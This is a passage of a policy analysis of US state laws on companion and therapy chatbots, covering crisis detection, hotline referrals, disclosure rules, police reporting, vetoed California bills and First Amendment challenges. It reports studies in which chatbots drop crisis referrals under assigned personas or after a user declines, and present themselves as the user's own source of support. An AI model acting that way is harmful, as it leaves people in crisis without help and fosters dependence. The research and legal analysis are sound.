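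The better threshold depends on the response. Let *B* be the good that a response does for someone in crisis, *C* the harm it does to someone who is not, and *p* the chance that the user is in crisis. Responding is worthwhile if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which means *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*). If a hotline number does 99 times as much good for a person in crisis as it does harm to anyone else, the operator should show it to everyone with more than a 1% chance of being in crisis. A police visit can do serious harm to someone who does not need it, so it calls for a much higher threshold.

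The referral duty requires only giving the user a hotline number, so a low threshold is reasonable. But someone who sees the same number whenever they mention a bad day may stop reading it.

Human review is much harder to provide at this scale. At ChatGPT's size, the low threshold would flag about 9 million users a week. If reviewing each user took five minutes, the company would need about 19,000 full-time reviewers, and even the high threshold would require about 3,700. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches through millions of messages and cannot keep up.

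OpenAI has tried to improve ChatGPT's responses as well as its detection of crises. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it said that work with more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80%. A year later, however, outside testers found that the suicide safeguards for teenagers had failed to alert parents (Chakarian, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, 2026). That same week, the advocacy group Common Sense Media found failures in five key areas (Bonifacic, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, 2026).

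### Whether chatbots refer users to help

Today's leading chatbots almost always refer users who speak openly of suicide to help. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The opening disclosures ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act. The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, 99.7% of the time in the first reply, and nearly all of these referrals named a specific resource such as a crisis line.

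Vaguer messages give less consistent results. *Please Reach Out* (Benson, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 840 prompts based on two standard questionnaires, one on depression and one on anxiety. The prompts cover 42 symptoms at four levels of severity, from no symptom to a severe one, with five wordings for each combination. Another AI model recorded whether each reply suggested a mental health professional, another health professional or a helpline, and it agreed with a trained human annotator on about 95% of replies.

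All eight models referred users far more often once any symptom appeared. Beyond that, greater severity sometimes led to more referrals and sometimes made little difference. The models were oversensitive at times. For example, all eight gave a referral in reply to "My energy levels have not changed much."

The models differed most in how often they offered helplines. Four did so often and four rarely did. When the prompts implied suicidal thoughts, as in "I want to go away forever," nearly every reply contained some referral, but three of the models suggested a therapist or other mental health professional more often than a helpline. Recommending only a therapist would not satisfy the New York, California or Oregon law, all of which require a referral to a crisis service.

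A helpline number can also be easy to miss. On average, the number appeared 66% of the way through the reply. In replies from Google's Gemma 3, an average of 885 words came before it. Oregon requires a link and contact information but does not regulate where in the reply they appear, so putting them at the end of a long reply would seem to comply.

Role-play produced the most worrying result for companion chatbots. Benson and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to play a fictional character, copied from descriptions of Character.AI characters with over 100 million chats each. Referrals fell significantly for all eight models, and by more than half for most of them, even when users described severe symptoms. Companion products commonly give a model a persona, so a model that passes a test without one may fail once an operator has it play a friend or lover.

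Six of the eight models were small ones that anyone can download, and the other two, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are no longer current. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about the best chatbots of December 2026. Nepal and colleagues tested newer and larger models, but without a persona, so it is still unclear how well those models would refer users while playing a character.

### After the referral

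A user in crisis may well refuse the referral. In the second part of the test by Nepal and colleagues, the scripted user turned down each referral with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you," up to ten times. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through an average of 9.94 refusals, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.01. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five product lines where the team could compare two versions, the newer one stopped sooner.

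Repeating a referral more often did not mean better care. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in 0.7% of its replies. The four Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal. Chatbots that gave up on the referral early were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which is the opposite of what suicide prevention courses teach volunteers. The courses train them to ask what is keeping someone from getting help and to work on that obstacle, but only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked about it.

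Oregon's "additional intervention" clause applies at this stage, when a user is still suicidal after the first referral. New York's and California's laws specify only the referral. But nobody has established which follow-up works best, so operators subject to Oregon's law will have to justify their choice with clinical evidence that barely exists for chatbots. The test was also limited because its user had no history and repeated fixed lines, and because the researchers queried the models directly, bypassing any safeguards that consumer apps may add.

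Whether a referral leads to help is even less certain. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that only a minority of people who see crisis line information while searching online about suicide then call. Programs that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes toward seeking it but have not, on average, changed whether people do, and those with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing. Benson and colleagues report that the evidence on helplines themselves is mixed. No study of chatbots seems to have followed users after a referral to see whether they contacted anyone.

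Some users in crisis may have no one else to contact. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis, and 32% said they had no access to a professional or peer at the time. Many participants regarded the chatbot as a way of seeking help. To such a user, a bare phone number may feel like a refusal, and a chatbot that keeps talking and helps them prepare to call might do better. Ajmani and colleagues argue that AI should act as a bridge to human support. The referral duty requires the first step toward that support. A referral is easy to provide and probably helps some people, but it is weak evidence that a user is safe.

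### Reminders that a chatbot is not human

The duty to disclose clearly makes sense when someone might mistake a chatbot for a person, and California's and Oregon's general notices apply in that case. New York requires repeated reminders even for users who already know they are talking to AI.

In a February 2026 opinion paper described by UW-Milwaukee, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that reminding users that a chatbot is not human may not work and could do harm. Studies show that people in relationships with chatbots know they are not talking to a person and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or mock them, and confiding strengthens their attachment. Laestadius warned that telling isolated people that their one source of support is not a person may make them feel more alone. Campos-Castillo added that a reminder could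 encourage a wish to leave this reality and join the chatbot. A young person who died by suicide had expressed that wish in a final message.

These warnings are plausible, but the paper is not an experiment and does not estimate how often reminders do harm. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on AI companions, also questions simple disclosure but makes nearly the opposite recommendation. It concludes that one notice may not prevent attachment, so operators may need to give reminders during emotionally charged exchanges, which is exactly when Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear reminders could do harm. A trial could settle much of this disagreement by randomly varying when users see a reminder and measuring their distress, attachment and contact with other people.

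A warning about what a chatbot cannot do may be more useful. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for stress and other problems. Half read a warning that it could not replace diagnosis, therapy or crisis care, and that they should contact professionals if their distress became severe. The warning made students much more aware of the chatbot's limits (by 0.96 standard deviations).

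Students who were more aware of those limits also expected to rely on the chatbot less and were more willing to seek professional help. This finding is only a correlation, and the students were reacting to a hypothetical product rather than seeking help themselves. Still, the warning gives users something to do, unlike the statement "You are not talking to a human." New York's law requires only that statement, but an operator could add the warning.

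### Who else sees the conversation

To detect a crisis, an operator's software has to examine what users write, including things they have told nobody else. The three laws neither require nor forbid the operator to pass any of this to the police, a doctor or a parent, although California and Oregon keep personal information out of the annual reports. The operator therefore mostly decides what happens to a flagged conversation.

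Two cases show why companies find that choice difficult. In September 2026 police in Florida arrested a woman who had written to Claude that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. OpenAI made the opposite choice in June 2025. It suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not alert the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's staff had already reviewed the account, so the failure was in the threshold for calling the police, not in detection.

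Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI to learn when each company might report a user without a government request. They judged the policies against criteria drawn partly from the rules for therapists and private communications. Under these criteria, a company should report someone only for a serious risk to life or safety, only after a human has reviewed the facts, and should share no more information than necessary. Normally, the danger should also be imminent and the target identifiable.

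No company met all these conditions. OpenAI came closest, with a safety notice that limits reports to imminent and credible risks to others, but its privacy policy allows sharing with governments for much broader reasons. OpenAI's policy is narrow only if the notice takes precedence, and the company does not say which document does. None of the six companies disclosed exactly which facts would lead to a report or promised to tell users afterward.

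Cheon and colleagues recommend crisis support or emergency services over the police for suicidal users. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement. The other five companies' documents leave open the possibility of such referrals. At the low threshold in the earlier example, seven out of eight police visits would be to people who were not in crisis. Cheon and colleagues also cite research that found that fear of forced intervention can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts even from clinicians.

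The same fear could make detection less effective, because a classifier cannot flag what people no longer type. The evidence for this is indirect so far. Views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance, but nobody appears to have measured whether chatbot users confide less once they learn about reports to the police. A law that requires detection could reduce the risk by also limiting what an operator may do with the result. Utah restricts the sharing of data from mental health chatbots, but the three companion laws set no such limit.

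### Enforcement and referral counts

New York's duties have applied since November 5, 2025 (State of New York, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The attorney general does not seem to have announced a case under them. An operator's failure to remind users that they are talking to AI would be easy to prove, but the law does not define how often an operator can miss suicidal thoughts and still have made "reasonable efforts" to detect them.

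Operators have not yet had to publish any referral counts under the California and Oregon laws. California's first reports are due from July 2027 and will cover 2026. Oregon's law takes effect in January 2027 and requires operators to report by the end of each year on the previous calendar year. Read literally, the law would make the first report cover 2026, before the duty existed, so useful figures from Oregon might not appear until 2028.

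Even then, the counts will be hard to interpret. A company could report a high number because many of its users are in crisis or because its detector raises many false alarms. Both laws also count every referral an operator gives, so a chatbot that recommended a hotline ten times to one person could add ten to the total.

An earlier version of California's bill required regular third-party audits and data on how often users or chatbots brought up suicidal thoughts, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. The enacted law requires no audits, and the only count it requires is of referrals. Neither California nor Oregon requires operators to report how many crises they missed. A company could estimate that number by having clinicians read a random sample of the conversations its software did not flag.

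## California's vetoed bans and the bans limited to children

In September 2025, California legislators sent Governor Gavin Newsom two chatbot bills. He signed the milder one, a companion chatbot law that imposed duties rather than a ban, and vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept many chatbots away from minors. A year later he also vetoed a bill that would have reserved psychotherapy for licensed humans.

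### AB 1064 and the words "not foreseeably capable"

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1064, and Common Sense Media sponsored it. The bill would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct, according to Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff*. That conduct included sexual exchanges and encouraging self-harm. *California Governor Vetoes 1 Chatbot Safety Measure* (Mealey's, 2025) also lists violence, illegal substances and disordered eating.

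Newsom vetoed the bill on October 13, 2025, hours after signing the duty law. According to Newsday, he wrote that he supported the bill's goal but that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Los Angeles Times' *State rejects AI safety laws as firms threaten exit* (2025) quotes another reason he gave, that California could not prepare young people for a future full of AI "by preventing their use of these tools altogether."

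That further reason is persuasive only if the bill would have covered general-purpose chatbots, since teenagers don't need a chatbot that simulates a romantic partner to learn how to use AI at work. The law Newsom signed defines companion chatbots in a way that may include ChatGPT. If AB 1064 was as broad, students could have lost a tool they used for homework.

Industry groups such as TechNet had run advertisements urging a veto. The bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media, blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that critics also said the bill would have required chatbots to give factually accurate answers, which would leave companies and regulators to decide what is factual. Newsom's office did not tell Axios what changes would have satisfied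 him.

### What a company would have had to prove

The test in AB 1064 was what a chatbot could foreseeably do, regardless of how often it did it. If a company wanted to offer 15-year-olds a companion built on a language model, a low rate of bad replies might not have been enough.

Testing cannot prove that a language model is incapable of a harmful reply. The model assigns a probability to every next piece of text, and training can make a harmful reply extremely unlikely but hardly ever impossible. If the company ran a million test conversations without a failure, the true rate could still be about three in a million. At 50 million conversations a year, the chatbot could encourage a child to hurt themselves in up to 150 of them. Real teenagers also write for months, set up role-plays and try to talk the model out of its rules, which most tests do not reproduce. A filter that checks each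 reply before the child sees it would lower the rate, but it would also miss some harmful replies.

Because of the word "foreseeably," a court might excuse a company for a failure that nobody could have anticipated. But after the Setzer and Raine lawsuits, no operator could easily call encouragement of self-harm unforeseeable, and each published failure makes later ones easier to foresee.

A court could instead have read the phrase loosely, so that a chatbot was "capable" of a harm only if the harm was likely enough for a careful company to guard against it. Many current models might pass that test, and AB 1064 would then have worked much like a standard of reasonable care. But companies would not have known which reading applied until a court chose one, and a cautious company would have assumed the strict reading and shut minors out. This is the most plausible way the bill could have become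 the total ban that Newsom predicted, though its supporters had not written one.

Some chatbots could comply even under the strict reading. Woebot, an early therapy chatbot, sent replies that its makers had written in advance. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) describes a study of 70 college students in which those who used Woebot for two weeks had lower depression. A company could also let a language model interpret what a child writes but choose only among replies that clinicians had approved. The product could still send an approved reply, such as "That sounds like a good plan," at the wrong moment, but it could not invent a harmful one. It would also be much less engaging, which some supporters of the bill might prefer.

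Supporters can reply that if no free-form model passes, children should not have one yet. Common Sense Media described the bill as a set of basic safety requirements that companies must meet before offering the product to minors, which sounds like premarket authorization. But drug regulators accept some side effects in return for a drug's benefits. A test of capability does not weigh benefits, so a companion that helped thousands of lonely teenagers and endangered one could fail it. If legislators want children off these products, a minimum age would be clearer and easier to enforce.

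### Connecticut's capability test

Connecticut has enacted a similar test, which takes effect in 2027. The law forbids a company to offer a minor a companion bot if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the bot "is capable of" specified harmful interactions. Most other states with companion laws instead require reasonable measures to prevent certain outputs to minors. Tobey and colleagues note that Connecticut's list of harmful interactions is broader than other states' lists. The law also defines companion bots broadly and may well cover ChatGPT.

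Connecticut's wording is slightly easier on companies than AB 1064's. California's bill banned the product unless it was incapable of harm, which reads like an exception that the company must prove. Connecticut's ban applies if the harm is foreseeable, which the state would presumably have to prove. The word "reasonably" also gives a court grounds to disregard far-fetched failures. Neither difference helps companies much when the harm is already well known.

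Connecticut's list also includes "offering mental health services," outside tightly defined exceptions. Improving a model can make it less likely to encourage self-harm, but it also makes the model better at offering mental health services. Any leading chatbot can take a sad 15-year-old through an exercise from cognitive behavioral therapy. A developer can train the chatbot to decline, but a persistent teenager may get around that, and the capability is still there. The same law requires operators to detect suicidal users and refer them to help. Together, these rules require a chatbot to be good at recognizing a child's distress but not foreseeably capable of treating it.

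Connecticut will soon test Newsom's prediction about AB 1064. If operators withdraw their chatbots from minors there in 2027, he was probably right. If they keep offering them with added safeguards, they will be relying on courts to choose the looser reading.

### Audits in California and forbidden behavior in New York

In his 2025 veto message, Newsom promised to develop a bill on children's AI safety that built on the duty law. SB 1119, which he signed on September 10, 2026, broadly fits that description. It requires companies to assess a chatbot's risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate those risks, and undergo an independent audit of their compliance with the law, according to the Associated Press story *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (ABC News, 2026). Legislators had cut an audit requirement from the 2025 law, and SB 1119 restores one for children.

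A company can comply with SB 1119 even if its chatbot can still cause harm. The protection the audits give will depend on how auditors examine the chatbot. An auditor who reads only the company's risk assessment would miss a chatbot whose responses become less safe over a long conversation, but one who posed as a teenager and messaged it for weeks might catch the problem.

A child who suffers actual harm from a violation can sue, as can a parent or guardian on the child's behalf. The session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to officials, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). If a company assessed its risks honestly and followed the law, but its chatbot still hurt a child, the parents would have to rely on older law such as negligence.

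New York's new law prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" in chatbot conversations with users under 18. A chatbot may not suggest that it is a real person with emotions, opinions or an actual relationship with the child. It also may not use flattery, send sexually explicit material, or encourage secrecy or unhealthy behavior. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on October 28, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1. The attorney general can sue, and the penalties can include damages, destruction of data and closure of the chatbot.

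An investigator can check for such behavior by posing as a 13-year-old, which is much easier than establishing what a model can do. But Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told AP that several categories are broad or undefined, which raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins." A chatbot that calls a 12-year-old's poem lovely may be flattering her. If it advises her to write her school report on volcanoes rather than glaciers, it has arguably claimed an opinion.

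| Rule | Status | What the company must do | What one harmful reply to a child would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1064 | Vetoed October 2025 | Offer companions to minors only if they are not foreseeably capable of listed harms | Strong evidence that the company should not have offered the chatbot |
| Connecticut | In force 2027 | Not offer minors a bot if it is reasonably foreseeable that it is capable of listed harms | Similar evidence, unless the failure was a freak |
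| California SB 1119 | Signed September 2026 | Assess risks, work to eliminate them, submit to an audit | Grounds for a private suit if a violation caused actual harm |
| New York | In force January 2027 | Keep a dozen kinds of behavior out of conversations with minors | Probably a violation, if the reply fits one of the categories |

Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, called New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country." Connecticut's looks stricter as written, because New York's lets a company keep offering its chatbot to children if it changes how the chatbot talks to them.

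### SB 903 and the case for licensed humans

California's second vetoed ban, SB 903, began as a near copy of the Illinois act, with the same title. Senator Steve Padilla, who also wrote the 2025 duty law, introduced it in January 2026. The Senate Committee on Business, Professions and Economic Development's *SB 903* (2026) summarizes the April version, which barred anyone from providing, advertising or offering psychotherapy unless a licensed professional conducted it. Like the Illinois act, that version counted emotional support, reassurance and empathy as therapeutic communication.

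Legislators narrowed the bill over the summer. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026), defined psychotherapy services as those that diagnose or treat a mental health or substance use disorder. It dropped the word "improve" and the reference to empathy, and excluded general wellness guidance. The bill would have barred companies from advertising psychotherapy through a companion chatbot or claiming that the chatbot was a therapist.

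Anyone providing or facilitating psychotherapy would have needed a licensed professional's review and approval before letting AI do any of five things:

- make therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- generate recommendations, assessment results, diagnoses or treatment plans;
- detect emotions or mental states;
- perform triage or screening.

For a company selling AI therapy without clinicians, this was still a role ban, with a partial exception. AI could have talked with clients unsupervised if the FDA had approved or cleared it for that use and it complied with federal health privacy law, but a professional still had to approve its therapeutic decisions. Without FDA approval or clearance, the rule's strictness would have depended on what "review and approval" meant. The rule would have resembled Rhode Island's if a psychologist could approve a chatbot once and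 hand it to a client, but would have made live conversation impossible if she had to approve every message.

Senator Steve Padilla's office concedes in *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots* that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Padilla answered that AI could be a tool for licensed professionals but "cannot be the professional itself." He had told the Senate committee that therapy works because of human qualities that AI cannot replicate, such as empathy, lived experience, ethical judgment and trust. AI has no lived experience, but the Therabot trial suggests that some patients can benefit without it.

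Associations of psychologists, family therapists and behavioral health providers sponsored the bill, along with a health workers' union. Scott Parker, who heads the psychologists' association, said a chatbot cannot provide the accountability that psychotherapy requires. As in Illinois, the sponsors' members had an interest in protecting their own jobs as well as their patients.

The opponents included TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce, the telehealth companies Teladoc and TimelyCare, and the state's hospital and medical associations. The California Medical Association had sponsored the state's rule on professional titles a year earlier, so it was not against regulating AI in health care. The California Medical Association and California Hospital Association argued in *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) that licensing law already prohibits AI psychotherapy, which would make part of the bill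 redundant.

California forbids practicing psychology without a license, but it is unsettled whether a software company is practicing psychology when its model talks to someone. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the American Psychological Association warned federal regulators in December 2024 that chatbots might be escaping the licensing laws. If the hospitals and physicians are right, California already has a role ban but has apparently not used it against AI therapists.

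Their practical objection was that the bill would restrict tools that direct patients to the right care, and legislators partly addressed it. Under the final text, AI could give someone a standard questionnaire, add up the score and send it to a professional, but it could not use the score to judge how urgently the person needed help. Before the last amendments, TechNet had complained of "a clinician bottleneck", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents* (2026). The final text would still have required a clinician for any result that led to a decision. If a telehealth company screened 10,000 people a day and a clinician spent two minutes on each, it would need about 42 clinicians working on this full-time.

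Azra Bihorac, who publishes Nonalgorithmic, defends the requirement with an example from Joshua Sharfstein, a former FDA official. Talking to a counseling agent may go well in moderation but badly at more than 12 hours a day, and Bihorac argues that a clinician, unlike software, can tell these cases apart. The example seems to support the opposite conclusion, since an app can count the hours and a clinician who sees only a questionnaire score cannot. A better argument for review is that a mistaken low score could leave a suicidal person waiting for weeks.

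### The veto of SB 903 and the law Newsom signed instead

The Assembly passed the final bill 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) reports that in his veto message he objected to the breadth of the restrictions, including the requirement for direct approval of routine screening determinations. He invited further work on preserving professional judgment without all of the bill's requirements.

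The screening objection has merit, but another amendment could have addressed it. The veto also blocked the advertising rule, which had little to do with screening. A company that advertises "AI therapy, no humans involved" probably complies with California's title rule, but SB 903 would have barred the ad if the product was a companion chatbot.

Newsom did sign AB 1979, which requires health facilities to take reasonable steps to protect a licensed clinician's independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. It also extends the state's medical confidentiality law to health care chatbots and bars AI from independently performing functions reserved to licensed professionals. That last provision is in principle a role ban, and it covers more professions than SB 903 did. But if it applies only inside health facilities, as the duty on clinical judgment does, it will not affect someone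 who confides in a chatbot at home.

Under the "reasonable steps" standard, hospitals must also work out for themselves what SB 903 would have specified for psychotherapy. On the same day, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would have protected clinicians from retaliation when they overrode a software recommendation. He objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would have to rule on clinical standards, which are outside that office's expertise. California law therefore protects a hospital psychologist's independent judgment, but she lacks the extra protection AB 2575 would have given her if her employer punished her for overriding the software.

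## Free speech and federal challenges to the state laws

A state ban that is not vetoed may still face a court challenge. The First Amendment limits both what a government may forbid people to say and what it may make them say. A role ban forbids a kind of conversation, and disclosure and referral duties require a company to deliver a message, so a company could challenge either on free speech grounds. It is unclear whether anyone has yet sued over a therapy ban or a companion chatbot law. Companies can also limit these laws by helping to write them. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes tech companies' efforts to word state safety rules so that they exempt key products.

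The best guide to how a challenge to a therapy ban would go is a case about a human counselor.

### Chiles v. Salazar

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado, treats clients only by talking with them. Some of her young clients are content with their sexual orientation or gender identity, while others want to reduce same-sex attraction or feel more at ease with their bodies. In 2019 Colorado banned licensed counselors from practicing "conversion therapy" with minors, meaning any practice or treatment meant to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The law let counselors offer acceptance and support, including to someone going through a gender transition. Violators risked a fine, probation or the loss of their license. Chiles sued only over the law's effect on what she could say, and did not object to a ban on physical methods such as electric shocks.

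Two lower courts ruled against Chiles. They treated talk therapy as professional conduct that incidentally involves speech, so they asked only whether the law was rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Most laws pass that test easily. On March 31, 2026, eight of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Chiles v. Salazar* that the lower courts should have applied a much more demanding test.

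They had in mind strict scrutiny, which requires the government to prove that a restriction on speech is "narrowly tailored to serve compelling state interests." The state has to show that it is preventing a serious harm and that it could not do so while restricting less speech, and few laws pass. The test generally applies to any law that restricts speech because of its subject or message. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to some other speech restrictions. That test requires an important interest but gives the state more freedom in how to pursue it.

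Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that Colorado could not turn Chiles's words into conduct by calling them a treatment. A state may restrict speech as a side effect of regulating conduct, but Gorsuch confined this to two situations. In one, the speech is closely tied to a separate unlawful act, as when someone offers contraband for sale. In the other, the law has nothing to do with the message, like a ban on outdoor fires that also stops a protester from burning a flag. Colorado's law fit neither description, because Chiles's clients could lawfully try to change themselves and the state objected to what she told them.

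The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because Chiles could tell a gay teenager that she would help him accept his orientation but not that she would help him change it. The justices treat viewpoint discrimination as the worst form of speech restriction, one that governments must nearly always avoid. Colorado replied that it was only enforcing the medical consensus that conversion therapy is harmful. Gorsuch pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association once classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and that under Colorado's argument a state could at that time have barred counselors from affirming their gay clients.

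The Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Court, reported that the justices strongly hinted the law would fail.

Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, agreed with the outcome but wrote separately about laws that restrict what health professionals discuss without favoring one opinion. She wrote that such a law "would raise a different and more difficult question." Courts sometimes relax strict scrutiny when they see no realistic danger of the government suppressing ideas, as they have in trademark law. Kagan thought the same might well be true of many rules about speech in doctors' and counselors' offices.

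Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, argued that states have always set standards for medical care and that any such standard favors some views over others. For example, a state can forbid a dietician to tell an anorexic patient to eat less. She would have let Colorado restrict what Chiles says as part of regulating treatment, and reserved the tougher test for states that use such rules to silence opinions. She warned that the decision might make speech-only therapies "effectively unregulatable."

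### Whether a therapy ban would survive

The argument against a role ban closely follows the majority's reasoning. An AI therapy app only exchanges words with its user. Illinois bars companies from offering that exchange if the words amount to therapy, so the ban depends on the content of the words, and calling them treatment does not help the state's case. NetChoice, a tech industry group that often challenges state internet laws, argues that the decision also rules out giving AI-generated content less protection on the ground that it involves technical or professional judgment.

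Illinois would struggle to defend its law under strict scrutiny. Protecting suicidal people is a compelling interest, but the state would have to prove that unsupervised AI therapy endangers them and that a narrower law, such as the duties in New York and Utah, would not be enough. The trials so far are too small to establish how often such products do serious harm. A judge would also ask why Illinois bans a therapy app but may let ChatGPT have the same conversation, because a law that ignores much of a problem looks badly designed to solve it. Vermont and Rhode Island could defend their bans more easily because both allow products that the FDA has authorized.

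States have a good argument that a therapy ban is viewpoint-neutral, because it applies whether the chatbot urges a gay user to accept himself or to change. Under Kagan's approach, that might be enough to avoid strict scrutiny, but only Sotomayor joined her opinion. Jackson would give states even more power, but her vote would bring the total to only three. Gorsuch wrote that restricting speech by subject is generally enough to trigger strict scrutiny.

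States can also argue that their bans are licensing laws, which Gorsuch said have traditionally set the qualifications for a profession, not the opinions its members may express. Colorado's conversion therapy law fit that tradition poorly because it barred licensed counselors from giving advice that the state conceded unlicensed life coaches could give. Illinois's law instead stops those without a license from providing therapy and does not restrict what licensed therapists say.

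This is probably the states' best argument, but it has two weaknesses. Gorsuch noted that the first state law to license counselors apparently dates only from 1976, which is too recent to count as a long tradition. And people can get a license by training and passing an exam, whereas no test result would qualify an AI system in Illinois, so the requirement amounts to a ban on the software, although a company can still hire licensed humans.

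A 2025 ruling on legal advice helps the states somewhat. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train nonlawyers to help poor New Yorkers respond to debt collection suits, which New York's licensing rules forbade. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, agreed that this advice was speech but held that the licensing rules were content-neutral and needed to pass only intermediate scrutiny. If judges viewed a therapy ban the same way, a state would have to show that the ban does not restrict much more speech than necessary, which is easier than proving that no narrower law would work. But the ruling came before *Chiles*, and a company challenging Vermont's ban would argue that its reasoning no longer holds.

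### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

Chiles is a person with views to express, whereas a language model produces text that nobody wrote or approved in advance. A state could therefore argue that banning the model's replies restricts no one's speech.

In the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment barred the families' claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. In one of them, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Judge Anne Conway declined in May 2025 to dismiss most of the claims. She said the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was not prepared to hold at that stage that they are. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her view, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

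Whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech may depend on how far people determined what it would say. Woebot's makers wrote its replies themselves, so those replies should have the same protection as a self-help book. Therabot's makers trained it on dialogues that experts had prepared, and they could plausibly say that it expresses their approach to therapy. OpenAI would find that harder to say about ChatGPT's advice on a particular user's marriage. This is a problem for the bans, because the specialized products they clearly cover may have a better claim to protection than the general-purpose chatbots they may miss.

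Even if a model's replies are not the company's speech, users have an interest in receiving them. Conway allowed Character.AI to rely on its users' rights, and a woman in Illinois could object that the state is keeping her from reading replies she asked for. In her dissent, Jackson argued that a patient's interest in hearing every opinion is weaker in medical care because patients cannot easily judge treatments. The states could make the same argument, though the majority did not adopt it.

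Lawsuits over actual harm look safer from free speech challenges than bans do. Colorado compared its law to malpractice liability, but the Supreme Court rejected the comparison because a malpractice plaintiff must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. That requirement gives speakers some room for honest disagreement. If a court struck down a state's therapy ban, the state could therefore probably still let an injured user sue the operator for negligence.

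### Which duties look safe

Disclosure and referral duties raise a different issue because they compel speech. The main exception allowing compelled speech comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that a state may require a business to give factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

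*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) shows the limits of that exception. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is controversial. The Court also ruled against a requirement that unlicensed centers tell clients they had no license. That notice was accurate, but California had not shown that anyone was being misled, and a center might have to print it in as many as 13 languages.

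A notice that a chatbot is AI states a plain fact about the product. California and Oregon require a general notice only where users might otherwise be misled, which fits *Zauderer* well. New York's repeated reminders are more vulnerable to challenge because they also go to adults who already know they are talking to AI, and the state has little evidence that these users benefit. But one line on a screen is a light burden, so the reminders would probably survive.

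Like the clinic notice, the referral duty makes the operator mention a service that someone else provides, but two differences favor the states. Hardly anyone objects to suicide hotlines, and an operator has to give the number only when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, whereas California's clinics had to post their notice for every client. Even under strict scrutiny, a state could argue that a phone number is about the least it could require to prevent a suicide. The detection duty is even easier to defend, because by itself it does not make the operator say anything.

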